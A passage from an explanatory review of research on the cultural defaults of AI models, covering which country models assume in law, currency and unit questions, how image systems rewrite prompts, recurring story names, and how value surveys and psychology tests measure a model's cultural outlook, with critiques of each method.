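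Mor-Lan and colleagues found that a country's regional score rises with the logarithm of the number of people there who speak the language. This logarithmic relationship accounts for 41% of the variation between countries, compared with 14% for a linear one. A country with ten times as many speakers scores about 0.19 higher. The number of speakers may partly reflect another factor, such as how much people write online about each country.

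They describe this as a bias towards populous countries, which assumes that every country should be equally likely. By this standard, a model asked in Spanish should give Uruguay's answers as often as Mexico's. If the model's answers instead matched the people likely to be asking, a country with ten times as many speakers would get about ten times as many answers. An increase of 0.19 on a typical score of 1 is only about a fifth more, so the models give small countries more than their share by population. This is partly because a reply that fits Mexico often fits several smaller countries as well.

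Neither standard is obviously right for a single reply. If a model always answers for the most likely country, users from other countries get all the wrong answers, as in the date example.

### Law and public services in English and Chinese

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested questions where a wrong assumption about the country can have serious consequences. They wrote 60 short prompts about taxes, employment, health care, courts and public services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed anything that pointed to a country. They gave each prompt in English and in Chinese to seven models, four from American developers and three from Chinese ones.

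Each model answered under three conditions: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be a helpful and concise assistant, and with an instruction to give only its "single best response". This produced 60 × 2 × 7 × 3 = 2,520 answers. A bilingual annotator, who did not know which model had written each answer, labelled every one by the country whose rules it mainly described. The table combines the results for the American and Chinese models and leaves out the "helpful assistant" condition. In that condition, 25% of answers in English assumed the United States and 45% of answers in Chinese assumed China. Another 28% of the English answers compared several countries, a smaller share than with no instruction, and 45% named no particular country, a larger share than with no instruction.

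| Prompt | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | No particular country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| Chinese, no instruction | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| English, one answer only | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chinese, one answer only | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

When the models were not told to give a single answer, nearly half of their English answers compared several countries. With that instruction, most of these comparisons disappeared and the share of American answers tripled. The instruction changed little in Chinese, because the answers were already either about China or general.

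In all three conditions, all seven models assumed the United States more often when prompted in English and China more often when prompted in Chinese. The language of the prompt mattered more than the developer's nationality. When limited to one answer in English, the Chinese models assumed the United States in 81% of cases, more often than the American models (70%).

Wang and Suresh ran the models at temperature 0.1, close to the setting at which a model with a 70/30 prior always gives the more likely answer. The 74.5% therefore measures how often the United States was the top choice across models and topics, rather than estimating the context prior.

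One person assigned most of the labels, but they seem reliable enough to support the main result. A second bilingual coder independently relabelled 150 answers and agreed on 83% of them. Disagreements at that rate couldn't produce the gap between English, where 74.5% of answers were American, and Chinese, where 2.4% were. Using human coders also avoided the risk that a language model judge would share the default being tested.

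The prompts raise more serious doubts because they are noun phrases that read like the titles of encyclopedia articles, and an article on "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" could reasonably be general. Someone who has just lost a job would ask something more specific, and might mention a city, a currency or the name of a benefit. Wang and Suresh present the prompts as a way to expose defaults and don't claim they are typical of what people ask.

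Some prompts also contain clues to a country. The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and the one on administrative appeals uses the name of a procedure in mainland Chinese law. In the English prompts, "labor unions" has the American spelling, and "antitrust" is mainly an American term for what Europeans call competition law. Only a few English prompts have such clues, so they can't explain most of the American answers, but every Chinese prompt uses simplified characters. Testing the same prompts in traditional characters would show whether the models associate China with the language or with the script.

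Real users' questions seem to produce fewer American assumptions. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave current models questions that people had asked chatbots in English. They counted an answer as biased if the question gave no sign of a country and the answer presented American laws, agencies or dollar amounts as if they applied everywhere. Depending on the model and the type of question, this happened in about 3% to 14% of answers without web search and 8% to 21% with it. With search, the rate fell for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but rose for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

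These rates aren't directly comparable with the audit's, since many everyday questions have the same answer in every country. They are also hard to measure. Two annotators agreed only weakly on what counted as American bias, even after discussing their disagreements (a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In one ambiguous case, a user asked for the easiest way to make the most money, and the model suggested eBay, Craigslist, DoorDash and Uber. The annotators marked this as American bias, although several of those companies operate in many countries.

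### Default currencies and units

Units of measurement suit this method because each country has a standard one and they are easy to convert. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models for facts about named places without specifying a unit. When asked for a country's GDP per person, the models answered in US dollars 80% of the time and in the local currency 17%. For weights and distances, they mostly used the local unit. They gave food prices per pound for the United States and per kilogram elsewhere. They gave distances in kilometres for Germany, Russia, China and Japan, and in miles 73% of the time for American cities.

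The dollar result is weaker evidence of an American default than it looks. Economists and international organisations usually report GDP in dollars so that readers can compare countries, and a Korean economist might do the same. The models may have learned a convention for reporting GDP rather than an assumption about the reader.

The default still makes answers less accurate for people who need another unit. Bui and colleagues scored accuracy as 100 minus the average percentage error, capping each error at 100%. For food prices in countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 scored 57 when asked for prices per kilogram and 29 for prices per pound. Using the local language didn't solve the problem. When prompted in Korean, the same model scored 38 points lower on GDP in Korean won than in dollars. Larger models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned step by step, usually starting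 from dollars and converting, but for currencies this roughly quadrupled the cost of an answer.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, removed the place as well. They showed models a photograph of an object such as a thermometer or a chair and asked in English for the temperature or the price, with an instruction to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. In a separate test, they asked the models where the user was from. With no clues, the models usually said they couldn't tell. When they did name a country, it was most often the United States, and one model, Qwen3-VL-32B, named it 94% of the time.

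Yet the models mostly answered in metric units, which Americans rarely use for temperatures or distances, and gave prices almost entirely in dollars. A single assumption about the user's country can't produce both results. If a model assigned the United States a probability of 0.94 and then followed American habits, it would answer mostly in Fahrenheit and miles. A model's stated guess about the user's country is therefore a poor measure of the context prior behind its other answers. That prior can also differ between kinds of questions, so a test based on currency may reveal little about which temperature units a model will use.

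How often each unit appears in English text explains only part of the pattern. Miao and colleagues searched a large collection of web text and found "USD" about twice as often as all the other currencies they tested combined, which fits the models' preference for dollars. But the models preferred metric units for speed, even though miles per hour and similar units were more common in the text.

### American norms, or the language of the prompt?

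LocQA appears to show American norms spreading into other languages, whereas the audit appears to show that the language of the prompt determines which country the model assumes. Much of the conflict comes from how the two studies count answers.

An answer in Chinese that describes the rules in China and then those in the United States would raise the US-bias score in LocQA, but Wang and Suresh would label it "several countries", a group that made up 12.4% of Chinese answers with no instruction. Both studies count answers that replace the local rules with American ones, and both found them to be uncommon, at 6.5% of replies in LocQA and 1.0% to 2.4% of the Chinese answers in the two conditions in the table. LocQA's US-bias score leaves out English, so it can't capture the American default in English, which is the audit's most striking result. That default does appear in the regional score,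 where the United States ranks ahead of other English-speaking countries.

The findings are fairly consistent. The language of the prompt mainly determines which country a model assumes, and the United States remains a common second choice. How often the United States appears depends partly on whether the model can list several answers. LocQA let models answer freely, and Mor-Lan and colleagues link the long lists to instruction tuning.

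Some difference probably remains. Chinese has a very large body of text about one dominant country, so a prompt in Chinese may suggest a country more strongly than one in Indonesian or Hebrew. Subject matter may also play a part, since models may default to dollars more strongly than to American employment law. When Miao and colleagues translated their questions about prices into Korean, French and Brazilian Portuguese, Qwen3-VL-32B could easily identify the user's country, but it still gave 29% of prices in dollars when there was no earlier conversation. It had to give one number and one unit, so it couldn't list the local price as well.

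Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same models LocQA's questions and the audit's prompts in the same languages. They would need to let the models answer freely in one condition, allow only one answer in another, and record every country that a reply mentions. If Korean replies mentioned the United States no more often than they mentioned Japan or Britain, most of what LocQA counts as intrusion would come from a habit of giving examples.

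## Which culture do a model's unmarked answers most resemble?

When an English prompt names no culture, a model's answer often resembles the one it gives about the United States, but not in every task. The resemblance is clearest when image systems rewrite prompts. It is inconsistent when a model generates metaphors, and it doesn't appear when models choose words such as "evening" or "most". In short stories, models have strong defaults that don't match published fiction in English.

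Unlike a question about the drinking age, a request to describe a wedding has no correct answer that would reveal which country a model has assumed. Researchers therefore compare a model's answers to two kinds of prompts. A marked prompt names a culture ("Describe an Indian wedding"), and an unmarked prompt names none ("Describe a wedding"). If the model's unmarked descriptions most resemble its descriptions of American weddings, it may be assuming an American wedding.

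### Measuring the distance between answers

To compare thousands of texts, researchers use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the angle between two arrows shows how much the texts differ:

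cosine distance = 1 − cos(angle between the two embeddings)

The distance is 0 when the arrows point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

Here is an example with invented distances from a batch of unmarked wedding descriptions.

| Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|
| A second batch of unmarked descriptions | 0.10 |
| American weddings | 0.15 |
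| Japanese weddings | 0.30 |
| Indian weddings | 0.35 |

Of the three marked sets, the American wedding descriptions are nearest to the unmarked ones. The first row shows the distance between two unmarked batches, which differ because a model words its answers differently each time. The American descriptions are only 0.05 further away than that, while the Indian ones are 0.25 further. Without the first row, a reader couldn't tell whether 0.15 was a large distance or a small one. One culture will also be nearest even when all the distances are large. At 0.60, 0.62 and 0.65, for example, it would still be the American one, although the unmarked descriptions would resemble none of the three.

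A large distance can have more than one cause. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) distinguishes erasure, in which a group disappears from a model's answers, from stereotyping, in which the group appears only as a cliché. A model's descriptions of Indian weddings could be far from its unmarked descriptions of weddings because its defaults leave India out, because it puts elephants and marigolds in every Indian wedding, or both.

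### Metaphors for time, death and freedom

In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for five concepts. The unmarked prompt named no culture, while each marked prompt asked for a metaphor associated with one of five countries (the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil). They collected 20 answers per concept for each prompt, or 600 metaphors in total, all in English. After averaging the embeddings in each set of 20, they tested whether the unmarked average was closer to the American average than to each of the others.

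| Concept | Unmarked answers nearer to the US than to | Unmarked answers nearer than the US to |
|---|---|---|
| Time | India, Brazil | – |
| Death | China, India, Brazil | – |
| Freedom | India | Brazil |
| Success | – | Japan |
| Family | – | – |

The other 12 of the 20 comparisons showed no reliable difference. The unmarked answers were never reliably closer to the American metaphors than to the Japanese ones, which fits poorly with the researchers' description of the pattern as "Western defaultism". The results for freedom and success are weak, because they are barely significant and one or two such results could easily occur by chance in 20 comparisons. The results for death are much stronger.

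However, the model's metaphors for death were very repetitive in two of the cultures, even though the prompt included an instruction to avoid clichés. In 17 of the 20 Indian answers, a clay pot shatters and the air inside it merges with the sky, an image from the Advaita Vedanta school of Hindu philosophy. Most of the Chinese answers described a fallen leaf returning to its roots.

Averaging embeddings makes a culture with repetitive metaphors look more distant than it is. Suppose each metaphor's embedding is the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, one for generic poetry and one for a specific image. A single metaphor is then 1 − 1/√2 = 0.29 away from generic poetry. If 20 metaphors use unrelated images, averaging mostly cancels the images out and the distance drops to 0.02. If all 20 use the clay pot, the distance stays at 0.29. The unmarked and American metaphors were fairly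 varied for most concepts, so their averages could be close together for this reason alone. Measuring the distances between individual metaphors and then averaging those distances would avoid the problem.

### How image systems rewrite prompts

Many commercial image systems rewrite a user's prompt before drawing it. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, tested this step in DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 unmarked English prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room". For the marked versions, they added a place and translated the prompt into a language people use there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They used 31 pairings of a place and a language, which made 8,960 prompts including the unmarked ones.

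They then calculated a markedness score for each marked prompt:

markedness = 1 − cos(angle between the embeddings of the rewritten unmarked prompt and the rewritten marked prompt)

Each place's score is the average over its prompts. The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom, between 0.24 and 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest score, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3. Places in the Middle East and North Africa scored slightly lower than Finland.

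Some of the American score is probably ordinary variation between rewrites. For example, DALL-E 3 rewrote the unmarked prompt "a family" as a picnic with five people of five different ethnic backgrounds, and another rewrite might well describe a different scene. Urman and colleagues collected up to five images per prompt from DALL-E 3 but used only the first in this analysis. Comparing all the rewrites collected for each unmarked prompt would show how much of the score comes from this variation.

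The design also mixes language with culture, because the unmarked prompts were in English and most of the marked ones weren't. A Finnish prompt might score high partly because it was translated, as happened to the Hebrew prompts that DALL-E 3 received in the study of image layouts. But language can't explain the whole ranking. Germany, with prompts in German, had the third-lowest score, lower than Australia and India, whose prompts were in English.

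A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Ohio. Urman and colleagues also looked at which words the systems added. GPT-Image placed "a lawyer in Finland" in front of snow-dusted buildings. DALL-E 3 added the Sydney Opera House and a koala for an Australian opposition politician, and pyramids behind an Egyptian out for a run. For Switzerland and the Nordic countries, 77% to 96% of the rewritten prompts contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words, such as "snow" and "chalet". Yet Switzerland's markedness score was only moderate, so the score is a poor guide to stereotyping. The systems also added clichés to American prompts, including picket fences, baseball and brownstone houses, but to a smaller share of them.

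To test whether the rewriting changes the pictures, the researchers took prompts for four English-speaking settings and gave both the originals and GPT-Image's rewritten versions to SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, two image models that don't rewrite prompts. The rewritten prompts produced more kangaroos in Australian scenes, more pubs in British scenes and more marigolds in Indian scenes. Even with the original prompts, the models added details such as bindis and curry to Indian scenes. The original prompts for the United States produced no distinctively American details. This is consistent with the models drawing American scenes by default, but the scenes may also have been too generic to place.

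### Cues about where the user lives

Miao and colleagues found that models without any cues preferred metric units but priced things in dollars. They changed their prompts much less. They wrote conversations between a user and a chatbot and left gaps in them for cultural details. In the neutral version, the user might mention "an online platform". The versions with implicit cues name a shop instead, such as Fnac for France, Flipkart for India or Coupang for South Korea. The explicit version is the same as the neutral one except that the user says, for example, "I am from France". Nothing else changes, so any difference in the model's answer should come from the cue. The 4,992 conversations cover ten countries, and each ends with a question about a picture.

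With one implicit cue, models named the user's country correctly about 80% of the time, and with two they were almost always right. But their choice of units and currency improved much more slowly. A model could recognise that a user was French and still give a temperature in Fahrenheit. People who had lived in the relevant country for at least five years chose suitable units in 91% of similar conversations. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models closed most or all of the gap.

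The researchers also asked questions with no single right answer, such as whether the time on a clock was "afternoon" or "evening", or whether a picture showed "some" or "most" of something. They counted how often adding "I am from ..." to the neutral conversation changed the model's answer. If a model assumes an American user, "I am from the US" should change the fewest answers.

| Model | From the US | Fewest changes | Most changes | Average |
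|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.8% | 1.5% (China, Israel) | 3.8% (US) | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.8% | 5.3% (India) | 9.8% (US) | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 6.8% | 6.1% (Brazil) | 11.4% (China) | 8.6% |

For two of the three models, the United States was the most distant of the ten countries. This is evidence against a single Western default for everything, but the differences are tiny. With 132 conversations per country, Qwen's 3.8% is five changed answers, one more than for the next country. Gemma changed 13 answers for the United States and 12 for Iran.

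With implicit cues, the United States was not the most distant country for any of the three models. It was never the closest with either kind of cue, but that could easily be luck. If all ten countries were equally distant, the chance that the United States would not be the closest in any of the six comparisons would be roughly 0.9⁶, or 53%. The models rarely changed their answers for any country, so this test can't rank countries reliably. It does show that the strong American default in prices does not extend to words for time and quantity.

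### Elias, Elara and the lighthouse

Stories are a good place to look for defaults because a short prompt leaves almost every choice to the model. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) ran five versions of the prompt "Write a story" 1,000 times each on a small version of the open model OLMo and on three commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a "keeper" in 48.1%. The name Elias appeared in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%.

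These stories differ from the fiction that English speakers publish. The name "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories but 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary English-language novels. It is also rare in the web text that OLMo was trained on. Word frequency in the dominant training language therefore can't explain such a default alone, though the language may still affect which stories the models produce.

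The names turn up in other languages too. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) compares the names that 19 models gave their characters with official registers of names. Elara was the name of 18.0% of named characters in English and was the second most common name in Spanish, French and German, at 5% to 8%. Of these four languages, only French had any overlap between the models' five most common names and the register's top five. Léo came first in both French lists, with 16.6% of characters but 0.7% of registered names.

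Several writers who tested an AI storytelling tool for *Fabula* (2026) found that when they deliberately left a character undescribed, the model made the person white, middle-class or both, often with a Western name. A character called Elias can therefore look Western to a reader even though few people in the West have that name. Identifying the country whose stories he most resembles would not be very informative.

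Even when a prompt names a nationality, a model's stories can differ only superficially between cultures. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for 50 stories for each of 236 nationalities. In most of the stories they read, someone lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition or organising a festival. Norwegian versions added fjords and forest spirits. Traditional Norwegian folktales often have nearly the opposite plot, in which the hero Askeladden leaves home to win a princess and half a kingdom.

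Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, had five models write children's stories in English on 125 topics for 193 nationalities. A classifier could identify the nationality almost perfectly from GPT-4o mini's original stories. The researchers then removed the words most closely associated with each nationality, such as names, foods and sports. After they had removed 9% to 17% of the vocabulary, depending on the model, the classifier did no better than guessing. The remaining wording was often the same across nationalities. For example, "loved to play" was followed in the original stories by baseball for an American child and cricket for an Indian one.

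Bhatt and colleagues call this a "culturally-agnostic" template, but they didn't test whether it belongs to one culture more than another. They had no unmarked stories to compare it with, and shared strings of words are weak evidence of similar plots or values. The result still matters for the distance method, because if names and foods make up most of the difference between marked stories, an embedding may mostly measure how many of these local details a story contains. An unmarked story with few local details would then be closest to the culture whose marked stories also had few of them.

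### What the word "American" adds

An embedding model may share the bias that researchers are trying to measure. If it learned from text in which America is the usual setting, it could rate a story that mentions America as similar to one that mentions no country, even when the stories differ in other ways. Researchers can check for this by using several embedding models and by removing the names of countries and cities before comparing the stories.

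Researchers can also make this comparison without an embedding model. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares a language model's internal activity just before it answers, with and without a country in the prompt. Among 75 countries, naming the United States changed the activity least in a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model. The more that naming a country changed the activity, the more it tended to improve the model's answers about norms there, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65. This is better evidence of an American default than a small change alone, because it links the size of the change to what the model gets wrong when the prompt doesn't name a country.

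Another difficulty is that Americans writing for each other rarely call a wedding American, so much of the text about American weddings just says "wedding". Adding "American" to a prompt may change the answer little because the word, like "ordinary", carries little information. But people also say "American" to contrast America with somewhere else, and then the word may add clichés. Of the 50 American stories that Rettberg and Wigers generated, 23 had titles beginning "The Last Train". A model could set an unmarked story in America by default and still produce a quite different one when asked for an "American story".

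Even a word that has nothing to do with culture can affect the comparison. Rettberg and Wigers asked for a "potential" Norwegian, American or Ghanaian story because early tests without that word often produced summaries of existing novels. When they later left it out, the model usually wrote in the country's language instead of English. Anyone comparing marked and unmarked prompts should therefore try several wordings.

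All these studies use countries as proxies for cultures. A request for an "Indian wedding" covers Tamil and Punjabi weddings, Hindu and Muslim ones, and village and city ones. The model may respond with a national cliché that few Indians would recognise as their own wedding. Its unmarked wedding could be far from that cliché and still be close to a real wedding in Mumbai.

A better comparison would use people's descriptions instead of the marked answers. Researchers could ask couples in several countries to describe their own weddings without naming the place, and record each couple's region, religion and language. They could then measure which couples' descriptions are most similar to the model's unmarked answers. Value surveys already provide human answers for comparing opinions, but nobody seems to have collected similar data for weddings.

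## Can value surveys and psychology tests reveal a model's cultural outlook?

Value surveys can show which country's respondents a model's answers resemble. For most models tested recently, that country is the United States, even when the developer is Chinese. But each result comes from one questionnaire in one format, and it can change with the language, the instructions or the order of the options. Tests from cross-cultural psychology have given conflicting results, and nobody seems to have shown that a model's survey scores predict what it does in ordinary tasks.

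### Giving a survey to a model

The World Values Survey asks people in many countries the same questions, such as "How important is religion in your life?" Researchers put a question and its answer options in a prompt and ask the model to choose one. They either repeat this many times or read the probability the model assigns to each option, then compare the result with each country's answers.

| | Very important | Rather important | Not very important | Not at all important | Distance from the model |
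|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | – |
| Country A | 15% | 25% | 35% | 25% | 10 points |
| Country B | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40 points |

The distance between the two rows is half the sum of the differences between their percentages. This equals the share of answers that would have to change for the rows to match. The country with the smallest average distance over many questions is the model's closest match.

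An early survey-based test is GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues published in 2023 using questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. *Which humans?* (2023) reported that language models' answers most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The resemblance was weaker for populations less like these (a correlation of −0.70).

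### American answers from Chinese models

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, used a 24-question survey designed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. It scores each country on six dimensions, one of which is individualism:

individualism = 35 × (Q4 − Q1) + 35 × (Q9 − Q6) + constant

Each Q is the average answer to a question about an ideal job, on a scale from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). Q4 is about job security, Q1 about time for personal life, Q9 about having a job that family and friends respect, and Q6 about interesting work. People who care more about time for personal life than job security therefore score as more individualist. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of their differences on the six dimensions.

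Luther and Brown gave the survey to six models in English and in simplified Chinese. They also tested cultural prompting, which means telling a model to answer as, or for, someone from a given culture. They told each model that it was an average person from China or the United States. Each model completed the survey 20 times in each condition. The table gives the distance to the United States, then to China. It omits the results for the American prompt.

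| Model | English | Chinese | English, "from China" | Chinese, "from China" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 / 299 | 120 / 234 | 139 / 177 | 63 / 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76 / 245 | 145 / 196 | 155 / 171 | 102 / 222 |
| GPT-5 | 77 / 223 | 99 / 213 | 268 / 164 | 182 / 149 |
| GPT-4o | 87 / 216 | 137 / 186 | 130 / 115 | 137 / 122 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 / 240 | 183 / 89 | 179 / 161 | 176 / 93 |
| GPT-4 | 192 / 128 | 185 / 228 | 165 / 161 | 168 / 230 |

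Five of the six models gave answers closer to those of the United States when prompted in English with no country named. Both DeepSeek models, which come from a Chinese company, stayed closer to the United States in every condition. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most American answers in the study when the prompt told it, in Chinese, that it was an average person from China.

Across the six models, switching the prompt from English to Chinese reduced the total distance to China by 15%. Adding "from China" to the English prompt reduced it by 30%, and making both changes reduced it by 22%. Some shifts overshot China's scores. When given the Chinese identity in English, GPT-5 scored −6 for individualism, compared with 20 for China and 91 for the United States.

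As a baseline for these distances, a program that answered "3" to every question would be 187 points from the United States and 192 from China, because every subtraction in the formulas would give zero. GPT-4, at 192 points, is therefore no closer to the United States than this program. The four most American models are 69 to 87 points away, which is much harder to explain without some American leaning in their answers.

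The wording also affects what the survey measures. Luther and Brown changed many questions from "you" to "the average person" to stop the models from refusing. If a model answers that the average person is seldom nervous, that is a guess about people and needn't match the model's own values. Since the question doesn't specify where the average person lives, the answer may reveal which population the model treats as average, which is closer to a cultural default than to an outlook.

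In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), the same researchers gave the survey to eight models and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. When the prompt named no country, five models were closest to the United States, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large wasn't close to any of the six. Cultural prompting brought seven of the eight models closer to the requested countries overall, but it backfired for France. When told to answer as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to Americans' than to French people's. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, was 209 points from France and 60 from the United States.

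The two studies give different distances for the same models. GPT-4.1 was 155 points from the United States in the first and 108 in the second, while DeepSeek-V3 was 69 points away in the first and 97 in the second. Part of the reason may be the constants in the formulas. In both studies, Luther and Brown based these constants on the range of scores across all the models and prompts tested, so adding a new model can change every other model's distance to a country.

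Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, avoided these constants and tested ten Chinese and ten American models. They used a 36-item questionnaire about moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia can be justified. They adjusted for the tendency to give high or low ratings overall, then compared each model's pattern of answers with that of each of several thousand Chinese and American respondents, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical patterns.

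On both surveys, all 20 models answered more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey questions, the average gap in similarity was 0.30, even though the researchers compared Chinese respondents with answers the models had given in Chinese. The gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Giving the survey in the respondents' language raised similarity by 0.04 on average, and so did assigning the model their nationality.

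The moral questionnaire gives weaker evidence. The average Chinese answers to it were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, so it reveals little about whether a model's outlook is Chinese. The World Values Survey questions passed this check, although Haslett and colleagues had to leave five models out of the main comparison because those models refused to answer some questions.

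Both research groups used models from 2025 or earlier. Neither showed why Chinese models give answers that look American, but the results are evidence against the idea that a model simply takes on the values of the country where its developer is based.

### Does a model think differently in Chinese?

Psychologists have found that East Asians and North Americans tend to differ on certain tests of thinking. When asked which two of "seagull", "sky" and "dog" go together, Americans more often choose the seagull and the dog, which are both animals. East Asians more often choose the seagull and the sky, which are related in everyday life. Psychologists call the first style analytic and the second holistic. They also distinguish an independent social orientation, which puts personal goals first, from an interdependent one, which gives more weight to the group.

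In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Lu, Song and Zhang tested whether a model's answers differ consistently between English and Chinese. They gave GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 seven tasks, running each 100 times per language. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose pairs of overlapping circles to represent a person's closeness to family or colleagues. They also judged whether someone's behaviour came from personality or circumstances, how likely things were to change, and whether arguments with absurd conclusions were logically valid.

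In Chinese, both models gave more interdependent and holistic answers. For example, they chose circles with more overlap and explained behaviour more by circumstances. Lu and Zhang told Dolan (2026) that the effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards" (*A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*). When told in English that they were an average person born and living in China, the models answered much as they did in Chinese.

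Those standards don't transfer well to models. Psychologists usually measure an effect by dividing the difference between two averages by the spread of individual scores. In a human study the spread comes from differences between people, but here it comes from repeated runs of one model, which may hardly differ. For example, in a later test reported in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked two models how often they would ideally feel emotions such as excitement. The ratings averaged 4.52 in English and 4.12 in Chinese. This 0.4-point difference counts as a large effect (0.93) because the spread was only about 0.43.

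Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, tried to replicate the result with eight newer models. Most of their experiments used 30 to 60 items, compared with the 4 to 12 used by Lu and colleagues. Sun and Wang found no consistent effect of language. In a task about the causes of behaviour, switching to Chinese raised Qwen's average rating by 0.57 points on a seven-point scale but lowered GPT's and ERNIE's by about 0.18. In the logic task, no model showed a reliable difference.

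However, their prompts could have suppressed the effect they were looking for. Lu and colleagues hadn't released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones. By their description, the behaviour task told models in both languages to answer as an "average Chinese person". In the original study, this kind of instruction had made English answers look Chinese. Their published sample prompt also instructed models not to assume unstated details such as cultural background, and to give a neutral rating if the scenario contained too little information. A model that followed these instructions would have little opportunity to show a cultural default. The replication shows that the effect can disappear when the prompt changes, but it doesn't refute the original finding.

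Hu and colleagues compared GPT-4o with ERNIE 4.5 on eight tasks, using separate image models from the same companies for drawing tasks. On the seagull question and others like it, the average preference for holistic pairs was almost identical in Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04), but these averages combine two opposite effects.

| Model | Chinese prompt | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
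| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |

GPT-4o was more holistic in Chinese, as Lu and colleagues would predict, but ERNIE was more holistic in English. Results on other tasks were also mixed. When models explained why a worker was late, their answers in both languages fit the expected pattern, though the differences were about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. When describing pictures, models mentioned more objects in English, the opposite of what the human studies suggest.

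A test can fail to detect a cultural tendency when a model always gives the most positive answer. When Hu and colleagues asked ERNIE in English how often it would ideally feel calm, positive emotions, it gave the maximum rating in all 100 runs. They attribute this to training that rewards a cheerful, helpful manner, but that explanation is a guess because they didn't test a base model.

### How reversing the options can change a model's nationality

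*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the most direct challenge to survey results. The researchers gave five models 180 four-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's full text instead of its number. This often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so moving only one answer in three by a single step changes the average by 0.11.

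Khan and colleagues don't report which country each model resembled before and after the change. How a reversal could matter can be illustrated with Luther and Brown's numbers. When asked in Chinese with no country named, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 64 for individualism and was 145.25 points from the United States and 195.75 from China. Suppose, using invented averages, that reversing the options lowered its average answer about job security from 2.5 to 1.75, after converting back to the original scale. The individualism score would fall by 35 × 0.75 = 26.25 points. Because the score would stay between China's 20 and the United States' 91, the model would move 26.25 points closer to China and 26.25 points farther from the United States.

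| Order of options | Individualism | Distance to the US | Distance to China | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0 | 145.25 | 195.75 | United States |
| Reversed | 37.75 | 171.5 | 169.5 | China |
| Average of both | 50.9 | 158.4 | 182.6 | United States |

Shifting the answer to one of the 24 questions by three-quarters of a step is enough to change the model's apparent nationality. A tendency to choose low numbers would cancel out if it were equally strong on every question, because the formula subtracts one answer from another. But the order of the answer options distorts the result when it affects some questions more than others.

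GPT-5's result in English is much more robust. Even if its individualism score fell from 85 to China's 20, it would still be closer to the United States (142 points away) than to China (158 points away). Researchers could easily report this kind of margin alongside each country match.

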